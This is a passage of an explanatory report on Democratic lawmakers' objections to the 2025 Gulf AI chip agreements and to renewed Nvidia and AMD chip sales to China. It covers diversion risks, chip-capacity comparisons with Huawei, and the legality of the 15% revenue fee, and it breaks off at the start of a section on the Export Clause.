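# Democratic Lawmakers' Criticism of the Gulf AI Chip Deals and Renewed Chip Sales to China

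## What was agreed, and which Democrats objected

In 2025 Democratic members of the US Congress objected to three Trump administration decisions about AI chips, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. In May the administration announced agreements that would send large numbers of these chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. In July it said that the American chip designer Nvidia could again sell China the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. In August President Donald Trump confirmed that the US government would take 15% of the revenue from those sales. The critics included Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mark Warner, and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi. Their objections concerned national security, the domestic supply of chips, export control law, and Trump's own finances.

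### AI chips and export licenses

Training a large AI model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times, and ordinary computer processors are too slow for it. Developers instead fill data centers with thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia sells most of these chips, and AMD, another American company, competes with it. The chips can also be used for weapons research, so the US government treats them as "dual-use", meaning they have both commercial and military applications.

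The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Congressional Research Service describes the system in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS keeps one list of controlled items and another, the Entity List, of foreign organizations it considers a risk. A company that wants to ship a controlled item to a restricted country or buyer must apply to BIS for an export license. BIS applies a presumption of denial to some destinations and a presumption of approval to others. In other cases it judges each application separately. It can also approve a foreign site in advance, as a "validated end user", to receive certain items without a new license each time.

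This leaves much to the discretion of the administration in office. Without a vote in Congress, BIS can require a license for a chip that a company has been selling freely and later grant that license, as it did with the H20.

On January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip export licensing to most of the world. It was meant to stop China from getting advanced chips, or remote use of them, through third countries. The rule had three tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries would have needed no licenses, while China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, fell into the middle tier. BIS would have approved data centers in those countries fairly readily, but capped the total computing power each company could place in each country.

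Those ceilings never took effect. Semafor's *AI chips in focus ahead of Trump's visit to the Gulf* (2025) reported on May 9 that the administration planned to overhaul the restrictions. The administration rescinded the rule on May 13, two days before its start date, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). The Gulf deals still needed Commerce Department approval under guidance that BIS issued the same week, Axios reported in *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*. A replacement for the rule was still being developed.

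### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in mid-May, and the chip announcements came in quick succession. Some were much firmer than others.

The Saudi part consisted largely of company announcements. Nvidia said it would ship 18,000 advanced chips to Humain, a new AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, for a 500-megawatt data center. AMD announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain, and the chipmaker Qualcomm signed a memorandum of understanding. Amazon and Humain said they would put more than $5 billion into a Saudi "AI zone" of servers, training programs and software for the kingdom's government. Axios noted that the announcements gave few details and that it was unclear who would have access to the chips or for what purposes.

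The US and UAE governments announced the UAE deal themselves. On May 15 the Commerce Department announced a framework for technology cooperation and the launch of a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The department's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, describes a ten-square-mile site, the largest of its kind outside the United States, with nuclear, solar and gas power. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, would build the campus. American companies would help operate it and would sell computing services from there to customers across the region.

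The best-known figure from the Gulf deals, 500,000 chips a year, came from anonymous sources. On May 13 Bloomberg reported, in an article Fortune published as *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), that the administration was considering annual imports on that scale until 2027 and that the terms could still change. Two days later, in a report the Malay Mail (2025) carried, Reuters cited two people familiar with what it called a preliminary agreement. Karen Freifeld's version, *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, gives fuller terms. The arrangement would run at least through 2027 and perhaps to 2030. A fifth of the chips, 100,000 a year, would go to G42, and American companies with large AI operations, such as Microsoft and Oracle, would share the rest. Counting from 2025, that comes to 1.5 million chips by the end of 2027 or 3 million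 by the end of 2030.

Bloomberg also put G42's share at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit for comparing computing power. One new chip can do the work of several H100s, so chip counts in this dispute depend on whether they refer to actual chips or H100 equivalents.

By May 16, the campus had been officially announced, the seller had promised Humain 18,000 chips, and the agreement to allow the UAE 500,000 chips a year was still a draft. Licenses came later and for smaller quantities. The first UAE permits covered chips for American operators and none for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. At that point Reuters still called the 500,000-a-year agreement preliminary, in a report The New Arab ran as *US approves Nvidia AI chip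 exports to UAE*. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department said it had approved sales to G42 and Humain themselves. Each could buy computing power equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors if it met security and reporting requirements, Bloomberg Government reported in *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

### The H20 and the 15% arrangement

Nvidia developed the H20 in response to earlier export controls. In October 2022, BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then slowed the data links between those chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. BIS restricted those too in 2023, and that November Nvidia announced the H20, a cut-down H100. The Congressional Research Service says it has fewer processing cores but fast memory, which suits it to running trained models, or inference.

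In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 too would need a license, out of concern that the chips would power Chinese supercomputers. AMD's counterpart, the MI308, also needed one. Nvidia said it would write down up to $5.5 billion as a result (Claims Journal, 2025).

The administration changed course in mid-July. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025) described the change as part of an agreement reached in trade talks between Washington and Beijing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected it to a deal over rare earth magnets, according to The Hill's *Democrats blast Lutnick for reversal on China, semiconductors*.

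On August 11, Trump confirmed that he had agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China for a fee, Nextgov reported in *Senate Democrats decry Trump decision to allow advanced chip sales to China* (2025). Each company would give the government 15% of its revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 or the MI308 in exchange for export licenses, according to The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Trump to walk back Nvidia, AMD deal*. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a stronger chip than any the controls then permitted for China, and this time the government would take a 25% cut, California Insider reported in *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*.

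### The statements and letters

On May 13, while the trip was still under way, Krishnamoorthi warned that the reported deals could let American technology reach China, as Export Compliance Daily noted in *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia*. He was then the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

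Schumer spoke on the Senate floor about tariffs, food benefits and chips at 10:30 a.m. on May 15, according to the Senate Press Gallery (2025) log. *Trump Reverses Course on Middle East Tech Policy*, a Fox News article reposted by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), quotes part of the speech. A local New York news report, *Schumer, Gillibrand blast GOP on AI chip deal and Medicaid cut proposal* (2025), includes his demand.

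The next day five senators and two representatives issued a joint statement, which the Office of Sen. Mark Warner released as *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump's Middle East AI* (2025). They attacked the Gulf deals but applauded the administration for its recent limits on Nvidia's exports to China, which Trump's officials agreed to lift two months later. On May 19 eight Senate Democrats (2025) wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Of the May texts, only their letter raised Trump's personal finances, in a passage on Gulf purchases of his family's cryptocurrencies.

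From July, the Democrats' objections concerned China. Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, ranking member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025), and five senators sent a letter a day later (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision*, 2025). After Trump confirmed the fee, six senators wrote to him directly in August (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China*, 2025), and fifteen members of the House Ways and Means Committee did so in September (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, *Sánchez, Ways and Means colleagues to Trump*, 2025).

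| Date (2025) | Authors | Addressee | Demand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Krishnamoorthi | Public statement | Strict safeguards on chip sales abroad; stronger export controls in statute | Export Compliance Daily |
| May 15 | Schumer | Senate floor speech | Halt the Gulf deal unless the administration can guarantee that no technology will leak | *Schumer, Gillibrand blast GOP on AI chip deal and Medicaid cut proposal* |
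| May 16 | Senators Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly; Representatives Himes, Krishnamoorthi | Public statement | Limit exports to trusted buyers and reasonable volumes, with credible security terms | Office of Sen. Mark Warner |
| May 19 | Senators Warren, Schumer, Slotkin, Coons, Reed, Warner, Gillibrand, Van Hollen | Lutnick and Rubio | Reconsider the Saudi and UAE deals | Senate Democrats |
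| July 27 | Representatives Krishnamoorthi, Meeks | Lutnick | Reverse course on the H20; keep export controls out of trade bargaining | House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats |
| July 28 | Senators Warner, Schumer, Reed, Coons, Warren | Lutnick | Reverse the decision to resume chip sales to China | Office of Sen. Mark Warner |
| August 15 | Senators Warner, Schumer, Reed, Shaheen, Coons, Warren | Trump | Abandon the plan; explain by August 22 how the fee came about, its legality, its collection and its use | Office of Sen. Mark Warner |
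| September 11 | Representatives Sánchez, Doggett, Thompson, Larson, Davis, Sewell, DelBene, Chu, Moore, Boyle, Beyer, Evans, Schneider, Panetta, Gomez | Trump | Reverse the 15% arrangement; have senior officials brief Congress on its terms and legal basis | Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez |

Twenty-eight members put their names to at least one of these texts. Schumer, Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons are each on four of them, and Warren and Krishnamoorthi are each on three.

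### Committee posts and the powers of a minority

Most of that core group hold committee posts relevant to the subject. Warren and Meeks are the ranking members of the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees, which oversee export controls and hear testimony from BIS officials. Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and Jim Himes is ranking member of its House counterpart, and both committees receive classified briefings on matters such as Chinese technology acquisition. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee and Coons on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon, so both deal with the military uses of AI. Jeanne Shaheen is the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The House Ways and Means Committee writes tax and trade law, so its Democrats took up the 15% fee. Sánchez is the senior Democrat on its trade subcommittee.

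These posts carried limited power because Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025. A ranking member can question witnesses at a hearing but cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena without the majority. Ranking members could still write letters, speak and introduce legislation. Officials generally don't have to answer such letters, and the senators' August 22 deadline had no legal force.

The one exception in ECRA is the right of the responsible committees' ranking members to request export control information from the Commerce Department. Meeks and Warren invoked this right on December 22, 2025, after the H200 decision, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025).

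A bill needs Republican votes to pass, and some Republicans shared the concern about chip diversion. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, also called for verifiable safeguards on the Gulf deals. On May 15, the day of Schumer's speech, members of that committee introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act. It would have the Commerce Department require location verification for advanced chips and make chipmakers report any diversion to restricted companies or countries.

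Democrats kept objecting in the same ways after the table's last entry. Krishnamoorthi condemned the November licenses for G42 and Humain in a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025). By February 2026, Ro Khanna had taken over Krishnamoorthi's post on the committee. That month, Warren and three other senators introduced a resolution against the UAE chip sales, after news reports of an Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. In a floor speech published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren urged the Senate to condemn the sales and call for their reversal.

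## Chip counts and shipment records: the security and supply claims

In May 2025, Democrats made four factual claims about the Gulf deals. Warner, Coons and colleagues (2025), in *Trump's Middle East AI Giveaway*, argued that China could get access to the chips through G42 and similar companies, that American developers would not get enough chips, and that data centers would be built in the Gulf instead of the United States. They also denied that China could supply the region if the United States refused. Eight Senate Democrats repeated the first three claims in a letter three days later.

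### Diversion and remote access

A buyer can divert chips by shipping them to someone the license excludes, or keep the chips and rent that party computing time over the internet. The senators feared both, and their letter warned that China's military could train models in Saudi and Emirati data centers.

As evidence, Warner and his colleagues cited G42's history of cooperation with China but gave no details. The letter said the two Gulf countries had partnered with the Chinese technology company Huawei, held joint exercises with the People's Liberation Army and built ties with Chinese military universities. The Hill's *Trump walks 'geopolitical tightrope' in AI race* (2025) reported that Moolenaar, a Republican, also recalled earlier concerns about G42. Some of Trump's own officials shared these concerns. In July 2025 Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that US officials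 were holding up the UAE sales over possible Chinese access.

A more specific allegation came a year later, when the Journal reported that the United States had learned from intercepted communications that China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and algorithms. Warren quoted this in an August 5, 2026 letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). If accurate, the report is evidence of China's intent, but it does not show that G42 cooperated.

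The administration replied that the deals had safeguards. Lutnick spoke of "strong security guarantees", and a White House spokesperson said the UAE had committed to aligning its national security regulations with America's and preventing diversion, The Hill reported. David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto adviser, thought verification would be easy. He wrote that AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an auditor can visit the data center and count the server racks.

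Counting racks can show that a rack is missing, but not who is using the others. A company that rents computing power sends its code and data over a network and gets back a trained model or answers, while every rack stays in place. To detect a forbidden user, an auditor would need to know who opened the account, who owns that company and how much computing it bought. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a "know your customer" scheme like those that banks run. In its analysis of the Gulf deals, ChinaTalk considered remote access much more likely than physical diversion, and noted that a rack count could miss physical diversion too, since someone could swap the chips inside for fakes.

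Weight does not rule out smuggling either. In March 2026 the Justice Department indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others over an alleged scheme to divert American AI chips to China. The department said "massive quantities of servers" had gone to China, Combs reports in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*.

As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that chips or computing time from the Gulf deals have been diverted. Sacks told a Washington conference in March that the fears had been "bogus", and argued that Iran would not be bombing Emirati data centers if they served China. The attacks are weak evidence, since Iran could have had other reasons for them. The lack of a documented case is not strong evidence either, because remote use of the chips leaves no shipment record.

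Smuggling is a separate matter. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He said this happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, and that the company had complied with export controls. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer. None of this is evidence about G42 or Humain, but Huang also said Nvidia had difficulty identifying the final users because they were not its customers, which applies to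 any data center that rents out chips.

The Chip Security Act, which Warren is backing in the Senate with Republican Tom Cotton of Arkansas, addresses the physical diversion of chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips, according to *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The department could choose periodic audits, a signal that reports a chip's location, or another method. Rehman objects that operators could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled audit.

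The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November, the act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the annual defense bill. On December 3, Scott endorsed adding a group of chip measures to that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Even if the act passes, a location signal will not show who is using a chip remotely.

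### The November 2025 approvals and Country Group A:5

The November approvals allowed G42 and Humain to receive up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The statement does not specify the security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it would have received under the draft UAE agreement.

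In July 2026 the administration went further for the UAE when BIS moved the country into Country Group A:5. Members of this group can receive many sensitive goods without individual licenses under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. For the UAE these goods include military items, certain satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Only the UAE government and recipients that BIS has approved by name can use the exception.

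BIS kept a license requirement for AI chips but waived it for an approved list. The list covers UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It also includes G42 and its subsidiary Core42, with no limit on the number of chips. G42 and Core42's approval expires on April 6, 2027, and they must become US companies by then or apply again. G42 plans to become owned mainly by American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Jerusalem Post summarized.

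In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the change by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support during the war with Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country.

Warren's August 5 letter challenged this reasoning. Citing Politico, she wrote that the administration had overruled career officials and that Commerce Department staff had warned the technology could reach China. She noted that the UAE, unlike every other country in the group, belongs to none of the four international arrangements that coordinate export controls. The rule's table supports her on the UAE, which is marked under A:5 but under none of the arrangements. Warren also described the UAE as a longtime hub for shipping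 illicit technology on to China and the Middle East, and linked the decision to Sheikh Tahnoon's investments.

Warren asked Lutnick for the department's risk analysis and any objections from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. A House letter from Representative Kamlager-Dove's office asked whether the president or White House staff had requested the change.

### American supply and data centers abroad

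The May 19 letter said Gulf orders would make American customers wait longer for chips. It cited articles from October 2024 and February 2025 to show that Nvidia's newest processors, called Blackwell, were backlogged until the end of 2025 and that OpenAI was struggling to get enough chips. The articles establish that there was a shortage before the deals, but they cannot show that the deals made it worse.

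Under the draft agreement, American companies operating in the UAE would have received four fifths of the chips, but startups buying chips in the United States might have gone without. How much those startups lost would depend on what limited growth in the United States. If chips were scarce and American buyers could afford all of them, each chip sent to the Gulf would leave one fewer at home. If the United States lacked the electricity to run more chips, Gulf power plants could run some that would otherwise have sat unused. ChinaTalk treated the limit on American growth as a central question and doubted that American technology companies needed Gulf money.

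Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would make companies give American businesses priority before exporting advanced AI chips to countries of concern. The Senate passed the original version on October 9, 2025, as part of its defense bill, and the two senators introduced a separate bill that November. *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (Warren, 2026) lists no later vote on the act.

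The offshoring claim also had Republican support. In July 2025, Warren and Republican Mike Rounds of South Dakota asked the administration to restore the parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that discouraged companies from building abroad, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Warren and Rounds Call on Secretary Lutnick and Secretary Rubio* (2025). They agreed with critics that the old rule was too complicated. The administration answers that the UAE must match its investments at home with investments in American data centers, a commitment BIS said the country had reaffirmed in July 2026.

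The planned Abu Dhabi campus could support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips, according to an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that ChinaTalk quoted. But as of November 2026, the world's largest AI data center was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Events have given more support to the lawmakers' warning about depending on the Middle East. Iranian missiles have repeatedly hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain, according to Just Security.

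### Whether China could have filled the gap

Sacks defended the deals as a win over China, saying that China wished it had made them and that Trump "got there first". The White House said the deals would help build the world's AI on American chips and models. In March 2026 Sacks described the UAE sales as a turning point in making American technology the dominant standard. This argument depends on Gulf buyers having had a Chinese alternative. Warner and his colleagues said the buyers had none, because China made fewer chips than the deals offered and its chips were inferior.

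Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress on June 12, 2025, that he estimated Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, with most or all going to Chinese companies, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. The draft UAE agreement alone provided for 500,000 chips a year.

The difference grows when chips are weighted by performance. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, rate Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 of an H100, and Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100s each. The table applies these ratings, assuming that all the Gulf chips are B200s or B300s, that a GB300 counts as one B300, and that all of Kessler's Ascends are 910Cs.

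| | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Draft UAE agreement, per year | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Huawei's 2025 capacity, Kessler's upper limit | 200,000 | 152,000 |
| November 2025 approvals, G42 and Humain together | 70,000 | 175,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger data center, November 2026 | 113,000 | 81,000 |

Measured by peak arithmetic speed, one year of chips under the draft agreement equaled about eight times Huawei's annual capacity. This measure leaves out differences in memory, networking and software.

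Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. The research group Epoch AI estimated its power capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then used that to estimate how many chips it could hold. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. The central estimate is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity and slightly less than G42's November 2025 allowance alone.

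Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 older 910Bs by the end of March 2026. These totals cover several years and may include chips assembled from stockpiled parts, while Kessler was estimating one year's production capacity. Still, they suggest that Huawei had far more chips to sell than his figure implied. Even if all of them had been 910Cs, they would have equaled about 1.15 million H100s, less than one year's supply under the draft agreement.

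China could have matched the November 2025 approvals, which were smaller, with about 230,000 910Cs, roughly a quarter of those sold by March 2026, but only by taking chips from its own developers. Huawei shelved its global AI chip rollout in September 2026 because demand at home exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

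Future supply is less certain. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that Huawei could make tens of millions of processor dies a year if SMIC, its Chinese manufacturer, gave Huawei all its advanced capacity. But finished chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's shortfall in that memory against Nvidia to shrink from a factor of 73 in 2026 to 11 in 2028. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total computing output is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up. Kessler himself warned Congress against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly.

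### The H20 and the choice of yardstick

The same comparison with Chinese chips was central to the H20 dispute. The five senators who wrote to Lutnick in July 2025 said the H20 and AMD's MI308 gave China capabilities its own chips could not provide, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner. Administration officials compared the H20 with the best American chips instead. Sacks called it "heavily deprecated", Export Compliance Daily reported. Trump called it obsolete and said China already had it, according to NOTUS's *Critics of Trump's Chip Deal Say It's Undercutting His Efforts*.

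The H20 computes much more slowly than the H100 but has slightly more memory and reads it slightly faster. Its peak speed is about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 15% of the H100's 989 trillion. It has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and can read 4 terabytes a second from it, compared with 3.35.

Training speed depends mainly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, because the chip processes large batches of text together and uses each number it reads from memory in many calculations. At peak speeds, a developer would need nearly seven H20s to do the work of one H100.

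Inference places different demands on a chip because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the model's parameters from memory for each token. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. An H20 can read all 70 gigabytes in 17.5 milliseconds, which limits it to about 57 tokens a second for a single user. An H100 needs 21 milliseconds, for a limit of about 48. The H20's advantage shrinks or disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can then read each parameter once and use it for all of them.

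More than 20 former national security officials and researchers made this point in their own letter to the administration, according to Export Compliance Daily. They said the H20 outperformed the H100 at inference and would support China's next generation of advanced models. Reasoning models need a great deal of inference because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The signatories also said each H20 used scarce resources that could have gone into chips for American developers.

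The senators' own standard only partly supports their claim. Huawei's 910C is about five times as fast as the H20 in peak arithmetic. The claim is more convincing on memory, which was Huawei's main bottleneck and came with every H20. Nvidia also had an advantage in software. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The senators cited China's eagerness to buy H20s as evidence of the chips' value.

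White House spokesperson Kush Desai accused Democrats of inconsistency, saying they had been "totally MIA" while the Biden administration let H20s flow to China. Nvidia could indeed sell the chip without a license under Biden. Warren did oppose the sales before Trump reopened them. In April 2025 she urged Lutnick to restrict the H20, according to the Senate Banking Committee, and the May 16 statement praised the recent limits on Nvidia. Both came after Biden left office, so they do not explain why Democrats had tolerated the sales until then. The former officials pointed to a change in demand in early 2025, when Chinese labs tried to order H20s in bulk after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model that January.

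The choice of measure matters less for the H200, which Trump later allowed to be sold to China. It matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory, so it beats the 910C on peak arithmetic as well. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. According to Legis1, the first official confirmation that H200 shipments to China had begun came at a House hearing with Kessler on July 14, 2026.

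## Statutes and testimony: the charge that export controls were traded and sold

In their letter of July 27, 2025, Krishnamoorthi and Meeks accused the administration of using a security control to bargain with Beijing. They asked why it had restricted the H20 in April and released it in July, but said little about how capable the chip was. After Trump confirmed the 15% payment in August, other Democrats said he was also selling export licenses, which they considered illegal.

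### The letter of July 27

Krishnamoorthi and Meeks began with the purposes that Congress wrote into ECRA. The act allows controls on items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US security, as well as controls that significantly further US foreign policy or fulfill international obligations. The two Democrats argued that using the controls as leverage in commercial talks undermined their core purpose (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

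They then compared sworn testimony with later remarks by two cabinet members. On June 12, 2025, Meeks asked Kessler, the head of BIS, whether any of the controls he had approved were meant to give the administration leverage in the trade talks. Kessler firmly denied it and said BIS based its controls on "an assessment of what would promote national security and foreign policy interests". In July, Lutnick told a reporter that the administration had put the chips "in the trade deals with the magnets". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip that we used" in Geneva and London.

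Krishnamoorthi and Meeks said these remarks contradicted Kessler's testimony. The conflict is less direct, because Meeks had asked about the aim of imposing a control, while Lutnick and Bessent were describing what the administration later did with one. Still, the Geneva talks took place in May and the London talks in early June, so by Bessent's account the administration had already used the H20 as leverage twice when Kessler testified. Kessler's answer may have been accurate, but it gave the committee an incomplete picture.

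In April the administration had said that H20s were helping Beijing develop AI that threatened American security. The two Democrats argued that if this was true, the administration was now letting China buy dangerous chips, and if it was false, the administration had restricted a major American company's sales to gain leverage in tariff talks. Bessent had also justified the reversal by saying that Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks concluded that officials had misled Congress in either April or July. Bessent's explanation is also hard to reconcile with Kessler's low estimate of Huawei's output at the June hearing.

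### Whether a security control can be traded

A third possibility is that the administration restricted the H20 out of real concern and later decided that obtaining rare earth magnets justified renewed sales. American manufacturers, including weapons makers, need those magnets, and Krishnamoorthi and Meeks themselves called critical minerals a known vulnerability of the defense industry. Because ECRA also lists foreign policy among its purposes, officials could argue that the law let them weigh the risk of selling the chips against the risk of losing access to the magnets.

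Lutnick's fuller account is consistent with this. In a remark that 15 Ways and Means Democrats later cited, he said the administration "held it up" and then, in the magnets deal, told China that it would resume H20 sales. In 2025 BIS also told makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses to sell to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service also noted reports that BIS had withheld new controls on China during the tariff talks.

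This explanation would clear officials of lying in April, but it would not satisfy Krishnamoorthi and Meeks, who objected to trading security controls at all. They warned that other governments would treat American controls as negotiable, and that allies might doubt Washington was sincere in asking them to restrict their own sales to China. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former US officials pointed out that the United States had previously rejected Chinese attempts to negotiate on such terms.

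The two Democrats also suspected corporate lobbying. They cited a New York Times report that Trump had made the decision by the end of an hourlong White House meeting with Huang, and inferred that he had not consulted the cabinet secretaries responsible for export controls. That inference is weak, since the secretaries could have advised him beforehand. The report also complicates the main charge, because if Trump made the decision partly for Huang, it was not purely a concession to Beijing.

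The public remarks cannot settle why BIS acted in April, since they concern what happened afterward. BIS's internal records from that month would be better evidence. A technical assessment of the H20 would support Kessler, while a memo linking the license requirement to the coming talks would support his critics. Lutnick may have to answer some of these questions on December 17, 2026, when he is due to give the Senate Banking Committee a sworn, transcribed interview about Nvidia, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*. CBS News reported in *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (2026) that the committee authorized a subpoena for him on December 3.

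### The ban on license fees

The administration could defend a trade for magnets as foreign policy, but a cash payment to the government is harder to defend that way. Democrats could also cite section 4815(c) of title 50 of the US Code, part of ECRA, under which "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application.

Six senators cited this provision on August 15, 2025, and said the fee might violate federal statutes and possibly the Constitution, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China Raises Legal* (2025). The Ways and Means Democrats were more certain in September. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025), they called the illegality "crystal clear" and compared the arrangement to a mafia shakedown. They also argued that if the chips were too dangerous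 to sell, no share of the revenue could justify selling them.

Trump supplied much of the critics' evidence. He recalled that he was giving Nvidia a release, so he told the company, "I want you to pay us as a country something."

Vivian Dong, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues in the Lawfare article *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that the payment is a prohibited fee because it applies to the very sales that the licenses authorize. A defender of the payment could reply that the government may not have "charged" it if Nvidia volunteered the money or promised it in a side deal. Trump's account weakens the claim that the payment was voluntary, because he described it as his condition. A defender could also point out that the ban refers to the handling of applications, whereas the 15% would come from sales made after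 BIS had granted a license. However, the ban uses the words "in connection with", which cover more than a filing charge.

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* found no judicial decisions interpreting the fee ban. ECRA also shields BIS from the usual judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Dong argues that a court could still intervene, because judges can stop an agency that violates a clear and mandatory prohibition. She says the plaintiffs in two earlier challenges to BIS failed to identify such a prohibition.

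### The Export Clause

The critics base their constitutional argument on the Export Clause in Article I, Section 9, which forbids Congress to tax goods exported from any state. In two rulings in the 1990s, the Supreme Court interpreted this clause strictly.

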